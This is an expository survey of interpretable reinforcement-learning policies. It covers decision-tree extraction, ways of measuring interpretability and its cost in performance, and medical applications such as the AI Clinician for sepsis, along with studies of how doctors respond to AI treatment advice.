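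The fraction is relative to the current bounds, so querying $x$ again at ½ would have compared it with 0.25. If the original action gives a reward of 1, the agent gets 0.8 in total. Extra queries are worth making only when they lead to an action whose reward is higher by more than the added penalties, so the penalty discourages large trees.

To extract the tree, the engineer gives the trained policy the widest bounds. If the policy outputs a query, that query becomes the first test. She then gives the policy each of the two sets of bounds that could result from the test. She repeats this on each branch until the policy outputs an original action, which becomes a leaf. In the example, the first test is whether $x$ is at most 0.5, and the next test on the "yes" branch is whether $y$ is at most 0.5. The policy may be a neural network during training, but the tree reproduces its behaviour exactly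 and can replace it.

This only works if the policy uses only the bounds on $x$ and $y$, not their true values. If it could use 0.3 and 0.8 directly, it would have no reason to accept the penalty for making queries. It could choose the best original action at once, by a calculation nobody could read, and there would be no tree to extract.

However, the problem is now partially observable for the policy. States with $x = 0.3$ and $x = 0.1$ look identical after the first query, though they may require different actions. Kohler and colleagues point out that the policy can't use memory to make up for this, because a test in a tree can't depend on how the agent reached the present state. The policy must also be deterministic, since a tree always makes the same test at the same node, but in some partially observable problems every optimal memoryless policy must choose some actions at random.

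CUSTARD eases the difficulty by using two functions during training. The policy uses only the bounds, while a second function, which the engineer discards after training, uses the full state to estimate Q-values. In Topin and colleagues' tests on CartPole, with trees limited to two levels, the three versions of CUSTARD averaged between 198.7 and 200 out of 200. On a task about making items from other items, CUSTARD's trees were about four levels deep, compared with about six for VIPER's, and earned nearly the same reward.

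### Failures on very small problems

Kohler and colleagues then tried this kind of training on seven small classification problems, each with just 16 data points, two features and two classes. A tree with two levels of tests could classify every point correctly, and the base task required no planning over a sequence of steps. In five runs on each problem, neither a version of PPO like CUSTARD's nor a related algorithm consistently found the best tree.

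To find the cause, they built a version that stores the policy in a table and calculates the Q-values exactly. It found the best tree every time, but performance suffered when they replaced either the table or the exact Q-values with a neural network. The iterative bounding idea is therefore sound, and the trouble comes from the approximations that make deep reinforcement learning practical. They left every setting except the learning rate at its default, so better tuning might have helped, though ideally 16 points would not require it.

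One common failure was a tree with no tests. A query helps only if the right queries and action follow it, which an untrained agent seldom manages. The agent therefore learns early in training to act without querying, and then rarely makes the queries that could lead it to a better policy.

Tables avoid these errors but don't scale. With $d$ features, $p$ possible fractions and at most $M$ queries in a row, there can be up to $(2pd)^M$ sets of bounds. For the toy problems, which have two features, one fraction and two queries, the maximum is 16. For ten features, nine fractions and five queries, it is about 190 billion.

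Kohler and colleagues avoid the partial observability in classification tasks, where the next data point doesn't depend on the agent's answer to the last one. The distribution of data points within any set of bounds is therefore fixed, so they can average over it and treat the bounds as the full state of an ordinary MDP. They prove that an algorithm for this MDP will come as close as required to the best tree.

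On the ward, among patients whose pressure is known to be above 65, the share with high lactate depends on how many of them the agent gave fluids four hours earlier, so it changes whenever the policy does. Kohler and colleagues leave the sequential case as an open problem. As a possible intermediate step, they suggest learning from a teacher, as VIPER does, because imitation reduces the problem to a series of classification tasks. A tree learned that way would again be a copy of a policy that may be too complex for a tree to represent.

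## How interpretability is measured and what it costs in performance

Researchers who train tree policies usually count nodes and treat smaller trees as more interpretable. A node count is easy to get, but it doesn't show whether anyone can follow the tree. This also makes it hard to tell how much performance a policy loses by being interpretable, because anyone who claims that a readable policy performs as well as a neural network must show that the policy is readable.

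### Counting parts and counting work

Ringer and Tokic count leaves because the number stays the same no matter how a programmer writes out the tree. They concede that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its features are clearer. The ward tree has three leaves whether it tests blood pressure or an unnamed number from a bedside video.

Counts are even harder to compare across different kinds of policy. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reports driving trees with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. That ratio doesn't measure how much easier the trees are to understand, because a threshold in a tree affects only the states that reach its test, while a weight in a network may affect every decision.

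The number of parts in a policy also differs from the amount of work needed to choose an action. A full tree with five levels of tests has $1+2+4+8+16 = 31$ tests, but each decision uses only five of them. A linear policy for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, has 32 weights, one for each combination of the game's eight features and four actions. It scores each action by multiplying the features by that action's weights and adding the results, then takes the action with the highest score, so every decision uses all 32 weights.

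| | Tree with five levels | Linear policy |
|---|---|---|
| To read the whole policy | 31 tests | 32 weights |
| To work out one action | 5 comparisons | 32 multiplications |
| To work out 200 actions | 1,000 comparisons | 6,400 multiplications |

The two policies are about equally long, but the linear policy is much harder to use. If a person needs two seconds for a comparison and ten for a multiplication, computing one action takes 10 seconds with the tree and more than five minutes with the linear policy, not counting the time to add up the products. A 200-step episode takes about 33 minutes with the tree and nearly 18 hours with the linear policy.

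A deeper tree reverses the comparison of size. With ten levels, it has 1,023 tests, about 32 times as many as the linear policy has weights, but choosing 200 actions still takes only 2,000 comparisons. A doctor who applies the policy to one patient at a time might prefer this tree, while a regulator who has to read the whole policy would prefer the linear one.

Totals for a whole episode are also flawed because they depend on how long the episode lasts, as Kohler and colleagues point out in their evaluation of distilled policies. A better policy would count as more interpretable in Acrobot, where the episode ends sooner if the agent swings up a jointed arm faster, but less interpretable in CartPole, where a better policy keeps the pole up for longer.

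### Tests on people

Researchers can also measure interpretability by giving people policies and testing what they can do with them. Kohler and colleagues cite several user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations, and an older study in which people's judgements of a model depended on its size. These studies used classifiers, so participants did not have to follow a series of actions.

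User studies of readable policies are scarce. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, observe that researchers who write policies as programs commonly show a few examples and claim the policies are interpretable. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an exception because it includes a user study. Paleja and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with a demonstration on 14 physical robot cars. The demonstration can show that the trees work on real hardware, but not whether someone who had read a tree could predict what a car would do next.

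A good study would have to test separately whether people can find the right action in a given case, foresee how the agent will behave over time, and notice a fault that the experimenters have planted. Someone might find the right action for a given patient in the ward tree within seconds and still not foresee that the agent will start and stop the vasopressor every few hours. The results would apply only to similar readers and tasks. People's ratings of their own understanding can't replace these tests, as the Ms. Pac-Man study of explanations found. Since such studies are slow and expensive, most researchers look for a substitute.

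### The cost of answering questions about a model

One substitute comes from the theory of computation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer certain questions about its models' decisions. They study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Such a model might take twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient and decide whether to give a vasopressor.

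A doctor might ask how few facts would have to change to reverse the decision, or ask for a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. In the two-test ward tree, low pressure is a sufficient reason for the vasopressor because the agent then gives the drug at any lactate level. Barceló and colleagues also consider checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient, and counting how many possible patients with certain facts would get the drug.

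| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | quick | quick | hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | hard (NP-complete) | quick | harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Checking a proposed reason | quick | quick | hard (coNP-complete) |
| Counting the patients who get a "yes" | quick | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

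A method is quick if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a quick method for the hard problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. To find the fewest changes that would lead a tree to a different answer, the computer works up from the leaves and stores the smallest number needed at each test. For a linear model, it ranks the facts by how much each one supports the decision and changes the most important first. Neither method works for networks in general.

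Trees are therefore more interpretable than networks on every question, which agrees with common opinion, but whether trees or linear models rank higher depends on the question. Counting is hard for a linear model because it involves finding how many ways there are to pick numbers whose sum stays within a limit. Barceló and colleagues add that a computer can quickly and closely estimate this count for a linear model but not for a network. They also show, under a further assumption, that certain networks with 6 layers are more interpretable, in their sense, than similar ones with 36.

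These results describe the worst case as models grow, so they don't apply to any particular small model. For example, a computer could instantly answer all four questions about the thirteen-number ward network. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their questions concern single decisions, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a model's overall logic.

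A related practical measure is the time a solver needs to verify a property of a policy. Bastani and colleagues, who developed VIPER, found that decision trees were faster to verify than neural networks. Kohler and colleagues object that trees and networks are verified with very different programs, so part of the difference may come from the software. A policy that is quick to verify can also still be hard to read.

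### Language models as readers

Bashir and colleagues use language models in place of human readers. One model, the explainer, receives a program and writes an account of it in ordinary language. Another, the reconstructor, receives only that account and a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. The score for a set $\Pi$ of $n$ programs is

$$\text{LINT}(\Pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} B(\pi, \pi')$$

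where $\pi'$ is the reconstructed program and $B$ measures, from 0 to 1, how similarly the two programs behave. A third model rejects explanations that contain programming jargon. Without restrictions on the explanation, the explainer could dictate the program line by line, and even a neural network could score perfectly if the explainer recited its weights.

The researchers tested the score on programs deliberately made hard to read. They compared winning entries from a contest for obscure code with ordinary solutions to ten programming problems. They also took 20 computer-written and 10 human-written policies for the strategy game MicroRTS and added lines that didn't change what the policies did. They used GPT-4 for every role in the scoring, and the scores fell consistently as the programs became more obscure.

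The MicroRTS result is weaker than it looks because each obscured version was also longer, so counting lines would have ranked the versions in the same order. The contest programs are better evidence. In one example, the ordinary program for listing subsets takes 13 lines and the obscure one takes four, so a line count would have ranked the obscure one as more interpretable.

The scoring is also generous, because the reconstructor makes five attempts from each explanation and only the best one counts. If an explanation is so vague that each attempt has a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is $1 - (2/3)^5$, or about 87%.

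Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the beginners meant to learn from the policy, or less knowledge of an unusual programming language. A stronger model might also reconstruct programs that no person could follow, which would raise the score without making the programs any clearer. They still regard user studies as the gold standard and recommend their score as an inexpensive check during development. They warn against training a system to maximise it, because the explainer might then learn to ignore the restrictions.

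### Forty thousand policies in plain Python

Kohler and colleagues wanted a measure practical for very large experiments. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 smaller policies for 16 tasks. Roughly 35,000 were for classic control problems such as CartPole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games described by lists of objects. The policies were linear functions, ordinary trees, "oblique" trees whose tests can combine several features, and small networks. Counting each size of tree and network separately, there were 15 kinds.

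They then "unfolded" the policies, rewriting each one as plain Python that performs one operation after another. They ran the programs on the same type of processor and measured how long each took to choose an action, as a proxy for how hard it is for a person to work out one action. They also measured each program's size in bytes, as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy. These measures correspond to the two senses of simulatability that Lipton distinguished.

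Without unfolding, policies of the same kind scored nearly the same even when one had many more parameters than another, because standard software hides most of the work in fast built-in routines. After unfolding, larger policies scored as less interpretable, as the user studies would suggest.

As in the arithmetic above, the ranking depended on the measure. Trees were more interpretable than networks when the researchers measured time, but when they measured size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

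No kind of policy offered the best balance of reward and interpretability on every task. On LunarLander a small network did best by both measures, and on Pong a tree did. On Seaquest, an Atari game whose state had 180 features, none of the distilled policies reached the score that Kohler and colleagues counted as solving the game. The largest trees had only 128 nodes, so the result doesn't show whether a bigger tree could reach that score.

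Kohler and colleagues also conclude that Pong requires a minimum level of interpretability, because the less interpretable policies failed. They suggest that a simpler policy may generalise better. However, they compared only the distilled policies, whose networks were tiny and trained with default settings. The original network was far less interpretable than any of them and played well enough to serve as the teacher.

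As a further check, they timed a solver on 500 random questions per task. One question for LunarLander might be whether the policy ever fires an engine towards the ground when the craft is already low. They kept only cases where the solver proved that the action could not occur, and compared only linear policies and networks because the same solver can handle both. Policies that were more interpretable by the two measures took much less time to verify.

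### Machine time and human understanding

These results show that the measures agree with one another and roughly with earlier user studies, but not that they track understanding. Kohler and colleagues tested no people, and they argued for unfolding partly because it brought the measurements into line with the user studies, so the resulting agreement is weak confirmation.

A processor also multiplies two long decimals almost as fast as it compares them, whereas a person needs much longer to multiply. Running time therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is to work through by hand. It also doesn't reflect that a person may lose their place in the twentieth line, or notice that six branches all amount to "keep the paddle level with the ball".

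Replacing `s[0]` with `blood_pressure` throughout a program makes it easier to read, but the increase in bytes would count as a loss of interpretability. A tree with meaningless features would also score as highly as one with familiar features if the feature names were equally long.

Both measurements are still useful for comparing two versions of the same policy with the same feature names, where a much smaller program is very likely easier to read. They are much less convincing for ranking a tree against a linear policy or deciding that a policy is simple enough to use in a hospital. Ringer and Tokic, who adapted this evaluation for their pruned trees, also call for user studies to find which measures match human understanding.

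### What a gap in reward means

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but her evidence comes from predictions on structured data. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually look for a trade-off by comparing the reward of a trained network with that of a readable policy. This gap mixes three quantities:

$$J(\text{network}) - J(\text{tree}) = p + s - n$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The true loss in return from requiring a readable policy, $p$, is how far the best readable policy falls short of the best policy of any kind. The tree the researchers found may fall short of the best readable policy by $s$, and the network may fall short of the best policy of any kind by $n$. None of the three can be negative.

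Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree outscored its teacher, a neural network, by 84 points. Requiring a policy to be readable can't raise the best possible score, so this result shows only that the network was at least 84 points below that score. On the walking robot Walker2d, the network outscored the tree by 2,102 points. That gap could come from a large loss in performance caused by requiring readability, a poor search for the tree, or both.

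Simple policies have sometimes done surprisingly well when researchers looked for them directly. Kohler and colleagues cite work by Mania and colleagues, who randomly searched the weights of linear policies and found some that solved standard simulated robot tasks. For a robot like HalfCheetah, with 17 features and six motors, a linear policy needs only 102 weights. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could calculate one action in about 17 minutes. However, each motor's force would depend on all 17 features, which makes it hard to see what the robot is doing.

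Paleja and colleagues also trained their trees directly, using gradients. Across six tasks, four of them about driving, the trees matched or outperformed the alternatives, with gains of up to 33% in the driving tasks. These results show that the loss in performance from using an interpretable policy can be small on some continuous control problems, but they can't show that it is zero, because nobody knows the best possible return on these tasks.

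### A proof for mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that the price is zero for one type of problem. Their maze has $d$ dimensions and $k$ obstacles, each a box with sides parallel to the axes. The agent moves one unit at a time along one axis, each move costs 1, and it has to reach a goal. For every such maze, some optimal policy is a decision tree of depth

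$$O(\log k + 2^d)$$

which means that the depth grows at most in proportion to $\log k + 2^d$. Each test may use a linear combination of the coordinates.

In two dimensions, the proof extends the edges of the obstacles into lines across the whole maze and adds lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each completely blocked or completely free. Inside a free rectangle, the agent can make its horizontal and vertical moves in any order without changing the cost. Mansour and colleagues use this to show that some shortest path always goes from one intersection of lines to another. A standard algorithm can then find the shortest routes between the intersections, however large the maze is.

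The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones. It then compares the corners of that rectangle. Suppose that the agent is on a horizontal line, between a corner at $x = 3$ that is 10 steps from the goal and one at $x = 9$ that is 5 steps from it. Going left is at least as good if

$$(x - 3) + 10 \le (9 - x) + 5$$

or $x \le 3.5$. At $x = 5$ the agent should go right, for a total of 9 steps instead of 12. It doesn't have to consult the tree again on the way, because the instruction is to keep going right until it reaches the corner.

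But the theorem measures interpretability by depth alone. With 50 obstacles in two dimensions, there can be 101 lines in each direction. A person then needs at most about 17 tests to find an action, with about seven for the column, seven for the row and three for the corner. However, the tree has to distinguish as many as 10,404 rectangles created by these lines, so it is too large to read in full even though it is easy to use. Kohler and colleagues object more broadly that Mansour and colleagues treat the policy as interpretable simply because it is a tree.

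The result also depends heavily on the number of dimensions, since a region in ten dimensions can have 1,024 corners to compare. The proof allows a fixed chance that the agent stays in place whatever action it takes, but Mansour and colleagues leave open other kinds of randomness, such as slipping sideways. They suggest that drug dosing in intensive care could be modeled as a maze in which unsafe doses are obstacles. The theorem gives no guarantee for dosing, because a patient's response to a drug is much less predictable than a step in a maze.

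### Linear Q-values and what they leave out

Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, also want to keep the policy simple, but they accept that a trade-off exists. They work with fixed records of past decisions, as a hospital or a shop might have, and assume a set number of stages. At each stage $t$ they write the Q-value as a weighted sum,

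$$Q_t(x_t) = \langle x_t, \theta_t \rangle$$

where $x_t$ contains the states and actions so far and $\theta_t$ contains one weight for each entry. They begin at the last stage and work backwards, fitting the weights each time to the reward plus the best Q-value of the next stage.

Errors in one stage carry over into earlier stages. The usual remedy, ridge regression, shrinks the weights so they don't follow noise in the records. Yi and colleagues replace it with a "spectral filter", which controls how much to shrink the weights along different directions of variation in the data, and they choose the overall strength automatically. They report that the method matched or outperformed the alternatives in simulations and on data from the video platform Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao.

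This shows that some of the performance loss attributed to linear models comes from how they are fitted. The method reduces $s$, but it can't reduce $p$, the loss from requiring a weighted sum. Imagine a drug that helps patients whose pressure is between 60 and 75 and harms everyone else. If the difference between the Q-values of giving and withholding the drug is a straight line in pressure, it can cross zero only once, so the policy can give the drug above or below some threshold but never only in the middle. A tree can do this with two tests, and a linear model could too if the designer added the square of the pressure as a feature.

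A linear model can also be long. With eight features and one number for the action at each stage, the tenth stage has 90 weights, because its input includes the whole history. Each weight has a clear role, but a manager would have to read 495 of them across all ten stages.

### When a trade-off appears

A size limit always lowers the best achievable performance when it rules out every optimal policy. Allender and colleagues proved that this happens for some MDPs at any reasonable size, and the earlier example of choosing between a short path and a safe one showed how it can happen with a small tree. Mansour and colleagues note that researchers have opaque systems that work well for Go, chess and protein folding, but no interpretable ones. Nobody knows whether interpretable systems that work well exist for these problems.

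Below that limit, performance often drops suddenly. Ringer and Tokic found that reward generally fell as they pruned their trees, and on most tasks it dropped sharply beyond a certain point. Before that point, a designer can remove branches with little loss of reward. On Acrobot, pruning even raised the reward for a while, possibly because the removed branches had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

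A policy's interpretability depends as much on its inputs as on its form. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict how interpretable their good policies were from the properties of each task. The number of state features accounted for 81% of the model's predictive power when interpretability was measured by running time, and 36% when it was measured by program size. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks. Part of the effect also arises simply because a linear policy multiplies every feature by a separate weight for each possible action. To choose an action, it needs 120 multiplications in Pong, which has 20 features and six actions, but 3,240 in Seaquest, which has 180 features and 18 actions. A designer who can describe the same situation with fewer and better features may therefore get an interpretable policy while giving up much less performance.

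Whether a study reports a trade-off also depends on what score it counts as good enough. Ringer and Tokic's tree for Walker2d scored 1,815, which passed their threshold of 1,500 for solving the task but would have failed Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 2,000. Ringer and Tokic's tree for HalfCheetah easily exceeded Kohler and colleagues' threshold of 3,000, although it scored far below its teacher.

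## Medicine and other uses where a transparent policy is demanded

Medicine is the usual example when people say that an agent must be transparent, because a hospital has to judge a treatment policy before using it. It can't try the policy on a few thousand patients to find out whether it is safe, whereas researchers who disagree about whether a simulated walking robot performs well enough can run the simulation again and watch.

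The case for a readable policy is strongest where mistakes do serious, irreversible harm, no safe test would reveal them, and somebody with the right knowledge has time to read the policy. High stakes alone don't create the need for one. If engineers had a simulator that behaved exactly like the real world, they could run a policy on it a million times and would have less reason to read it, however harmful a mistake might be. Medical agents also differ in their authority, since some suggest hypotheses for research, some advise a doctor and some control a device. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) holds that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible the agent's actions are.

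### Learning treatment from records

Trial and error on patients would be unethical, so researchers train treatment policies on hospital records, which contain patients' measurements, the treatments doctors chose and the outcomes.

Patient records don't show what would have happened under a different treatment. Suppose doctors give a vasopressor sooner to patients with mottled skin, a sign of shock, but nobody records the mottling. Among patients with the same recorded blood pressure and lactate, those who get the drug are sicker and die more often, so an agent may learn that the drug is harmful. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) lists a doctor's overall impression of the patient as another factor missing from records, and advises treating most recommendations learned this way as hypotheses.

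Rare treatments cause a different problem because their estimated values may be high by chance. Severely ill patients often die under the usual treatments, so those treatments have low estimated values. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports the criticism that an agent may therefore recommend dangerous treatments for these patients.

Researchers also have to estimate from records how well a new policy would perform. They call this off-policy evaluation, because doctors following their own policy produced the data. A common method gives patient $i$ the weight

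$$\rho_i=\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and estimates the new policy's value as

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i\,G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the return that patient $i$'s record shows. Patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have done count for a lot, and the others count for little or nothing.

This can make a terrible policy look excellent. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have normal blood pressure and get no vasopressor, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are in shock and all get the drug, and 20 of them survive. The survival rate under the doctors is 77%. A policy of never giving the drug matches the doctors' decisions only for the first 60 patients, so the method excludes everyone in shock and estimates survival at 95%. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware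 Control* (2021) warns of this case and does not use such estimates at all.

Long treatments make the estimates noisier. A three-day treatment with a decision every four hours involves 18 decisions. If doctors' choices agree with the new policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, only about 2% of patients match it throughout ($0.8^{18}\approx 0.018$), and the estimate depends almost entirely on them. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) calls all the usual estimators unreliable for managing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Without an experiment or a reliable estimate, having a doctor read the policy is one of the few ways to check it before use.

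### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known attempt at such a policy, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. The researchers used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital, each divided into four-hour steps with 48 measurements. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states with a clustering algorithm and combined five levels of each treatment into 25 actions. They then estimated the transition probabilities by counting, set the reward at 100 for survival and −100 for death, and solved the resulting MDP.

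Komorowski and colleagues then evaluated the policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They estimated the median value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. On a scale from −100 to 100, and ignoring discounting, this is like cutting deaths from about 22% to 8%. They note that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years, so an improvement this large is a reason to look harder at the method.

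The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave roughly the recommended doses, but this doesn't show that those doses were better. Doctors gave a vasopressor dose close to the recommended one 58% of the time, but they gave any vasopressor only 17% of the time. At least 41 of those 58 percentage points must therefore be cases where no vasopressor was recommended or given, and patients who need none are generally less ill.

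Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did for most of the 500 models Komorowski's team built. They suspected that the evaluation ignored the hardest cases. They also objected to the four-hour time steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers under a vasopressor within one step, the record may show a patient with normal blood pressure getting the drug, and an agent could learn to copy that.

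In an attempt to recreate the system, the new agent advised no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mmHg for hours. This is weak evidence about the original system, because the recreation used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients and so can't be compared with the other scores. They argued that their policy doesn't share this bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This answers the charge that the agent simply learned to do nothing, but they also conceded that the estimator can rank a useless policy above the doctors, which leaves little support for the figure of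 84.5. They added that doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other states, nearly a third of the total, doctors chose it 5% of the time or less.

The 2018 paper described the decisions as "clinically interpretable". The policy is a table of 750 entries, short enough for a person to read, but each state is a cluster in 48 dimensions. A doctor could see that the policy assigns action 8 to state 517 without knowing what kind of patient is in that state. The paper based its claim instead on separate models that predicted when the doctors or the AI Clinician would give each drug, and on a ranking of the measurements those models used. This is a post-hoc explanation of the policy as a whole. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that it doesn't explain the advice for an individual patient, and wrote that the system was nowhere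 near ready to recommend doses directly.

### Nineteen recommendations that doctors can inspect

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, designed a policy that doctors could criticise before anyone used it. They used records of 15,653 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In these records they looked for "decision regions", groups of similar patients to whom doctors gave different treatments. An agent needs to give advice only in these regions, because elsewhere it can follow what doctors already agree on. This reduced 102,844 moments in the records to 19 regions. In each one, the policy recommends fluids, a vasopressor, both or neither.

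With so few states, the researchers could solve the MDP exactly, and they did so for three rewards, based on blood pressure, the risk of death and actual survival. On the test patients, doctors' practice scored −0.67 and the three policies scored between −0.48 and −0.30. The policies' recommendations stay close to what doctors do, so their estimates used the equivalent of 705 to 785 patients, compared with 1,000 for the doctors' own policy. Zhang and colleagues still treat the scores only as a reason to inspect the policies.

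On inspection, the policies' advice varied in quality. In one region, where patients had slightly low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring readings, doctors tended to give a vasopressor. Two of the policies recommended no treatment, which seemed reasonable. In another region, the policies recommended both fluid and a vasopressor for patients who had already received large amounts of each and needed a lot of oxygen. Doctors may avoid giving such patients more fluid because it can enter the lungs, so this advice needed further investigation.

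In the two regions with the lowest pressures, two of the policies recommended no treatment. Critics of the AI Clinician had feared this pattern, and a doctor can find it within minutes in a chart of 19 recommendations. The pattern isn't necessarily wrong, because some of these patients may have been beyond help. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy, hoping to learn why, but found no reasons in them for specific treatments.

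The policy is less transparent than a list of 19 rules might suggest. The computer assigns patients to regions using a learned similarity measure and a clustering procedure, and doctors see each region's average readings, not a simple test for membership. The framework also ignores doses. Still, it supports the idea that letting doctors read a policy helps improve it. Doctors' comments on earlier versions led the researchers to add features and focus on pressures below 65, and the survival-based policy's advantage over current practice grew from 0.15 to 0.37.

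### Short rules and descriptions of doctors' practice

Statisticians have long studied sequences of treatment rules, called "dynamic treatment regimes", and some of them write each rule as a short list of if-then statements. In *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Cynthia Rudin (2017) searched for lists that balance patients' outcomes against the cost of treatments and tests. The order of the statements affects the cost. For example, a list that checks blood pressure first never needs a lactate test for a patient in shock, because low blood pressure alone leads to a vasopressor. A doctor can memorize such a list, and a hospital can test it in an ordinary trial, but its medical value depends on the same incomplete records as any other policy's.

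Other researchers use readable policies to describe what doctors already do. INTERPOLE, which Alihan Hüyük and colleagues introduced in *Explaining by Imitating* (2021), assumes that a doctor holds a belief about the patient's hidden condition and revises it after each observation. It uses records to estimate how she revises the belief and the level of belief at which she acts. It allows for biased revisions and poor decisions. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, the researchers used it to examine when doctors order brain scans. POETREE, by Alizée Pace, Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar (2022), instead learns a decision tree that changes as the patient's history grows.

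These models should be judged by how closely they match doctors' decisions, because they aren't meant to treat patients. A hospital could use one to find a ward that orders scans unusually late. The models could also help with off-policy evaluation, which requires the probability that a doctor would have chosen each treatment. If the model that estimates this probability is readable, doctors can say whether it describes how they make decisions.

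### How advice and explanations change prescriptions

A policy that advises doctors affects patients only through what the doctors do with the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluids and vasopressor for patients described on a screen. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 patients. For some, the doctor had only the patient's data. For others, the screen also showed what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. This is how far the extra information moved the average prescription for the same patients, in either direction:

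| Extra information | Fluids (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts in both AI conditions were statistically significant, but those from other doctors' doses were not. Adding the explanation made no appreciable difference. On average, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice, which is another reason to distrust self-reports.

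The explanation was poor. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average of the assigned state, so it showed why the system had put the patient in that state but not why the dose was right for that state. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation was basic, and some doctors said that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The study also had no correct doses for comparison, so a larger shift wasn't necessarily an improvement.

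Hospitals most need to know whether doctors reject bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis and saw advice written by the researchers, which was safe in four cases and unsafe in two. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

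The screen offered four kinds of explanation, including the difference in Q-value between treatments and the training patients who had most influenced the advice. The 19 doctors whose eye movements were tracked looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They apparently recognised the danger from their own knowledge. Festor and colleagues caution that doctors may be worse at stopping bad advice in practice, because the unsafe doses in the study were extreme. Less obvious errors may get through. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem, and another in which explanations failed to protect doctors from deliberately poor advice on psychiatric drugs.

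Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested advice with more realistic faults. In the records of 6,928 patients, their system's recommendations improved on doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex cases with one of three types of advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although they would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time by following every recommendation. Those who saw a less prescriptive type of advice chose it only 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a weak one, made the physicians reconsider their own assessment.

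These results suggest that giving doctors more information does not always improve their decisions. But Zhang and colleagues gave doctors a whole readable policy to inspect in advance, and none of the three experiments did. They tested advice at the bedside, where a doctor has a minute or two and can rely on what she knows about the patient. An explanation might help her little there, but she might still learn a great deal from spending an hour with the full set of recommendations before the hospital adopts them.

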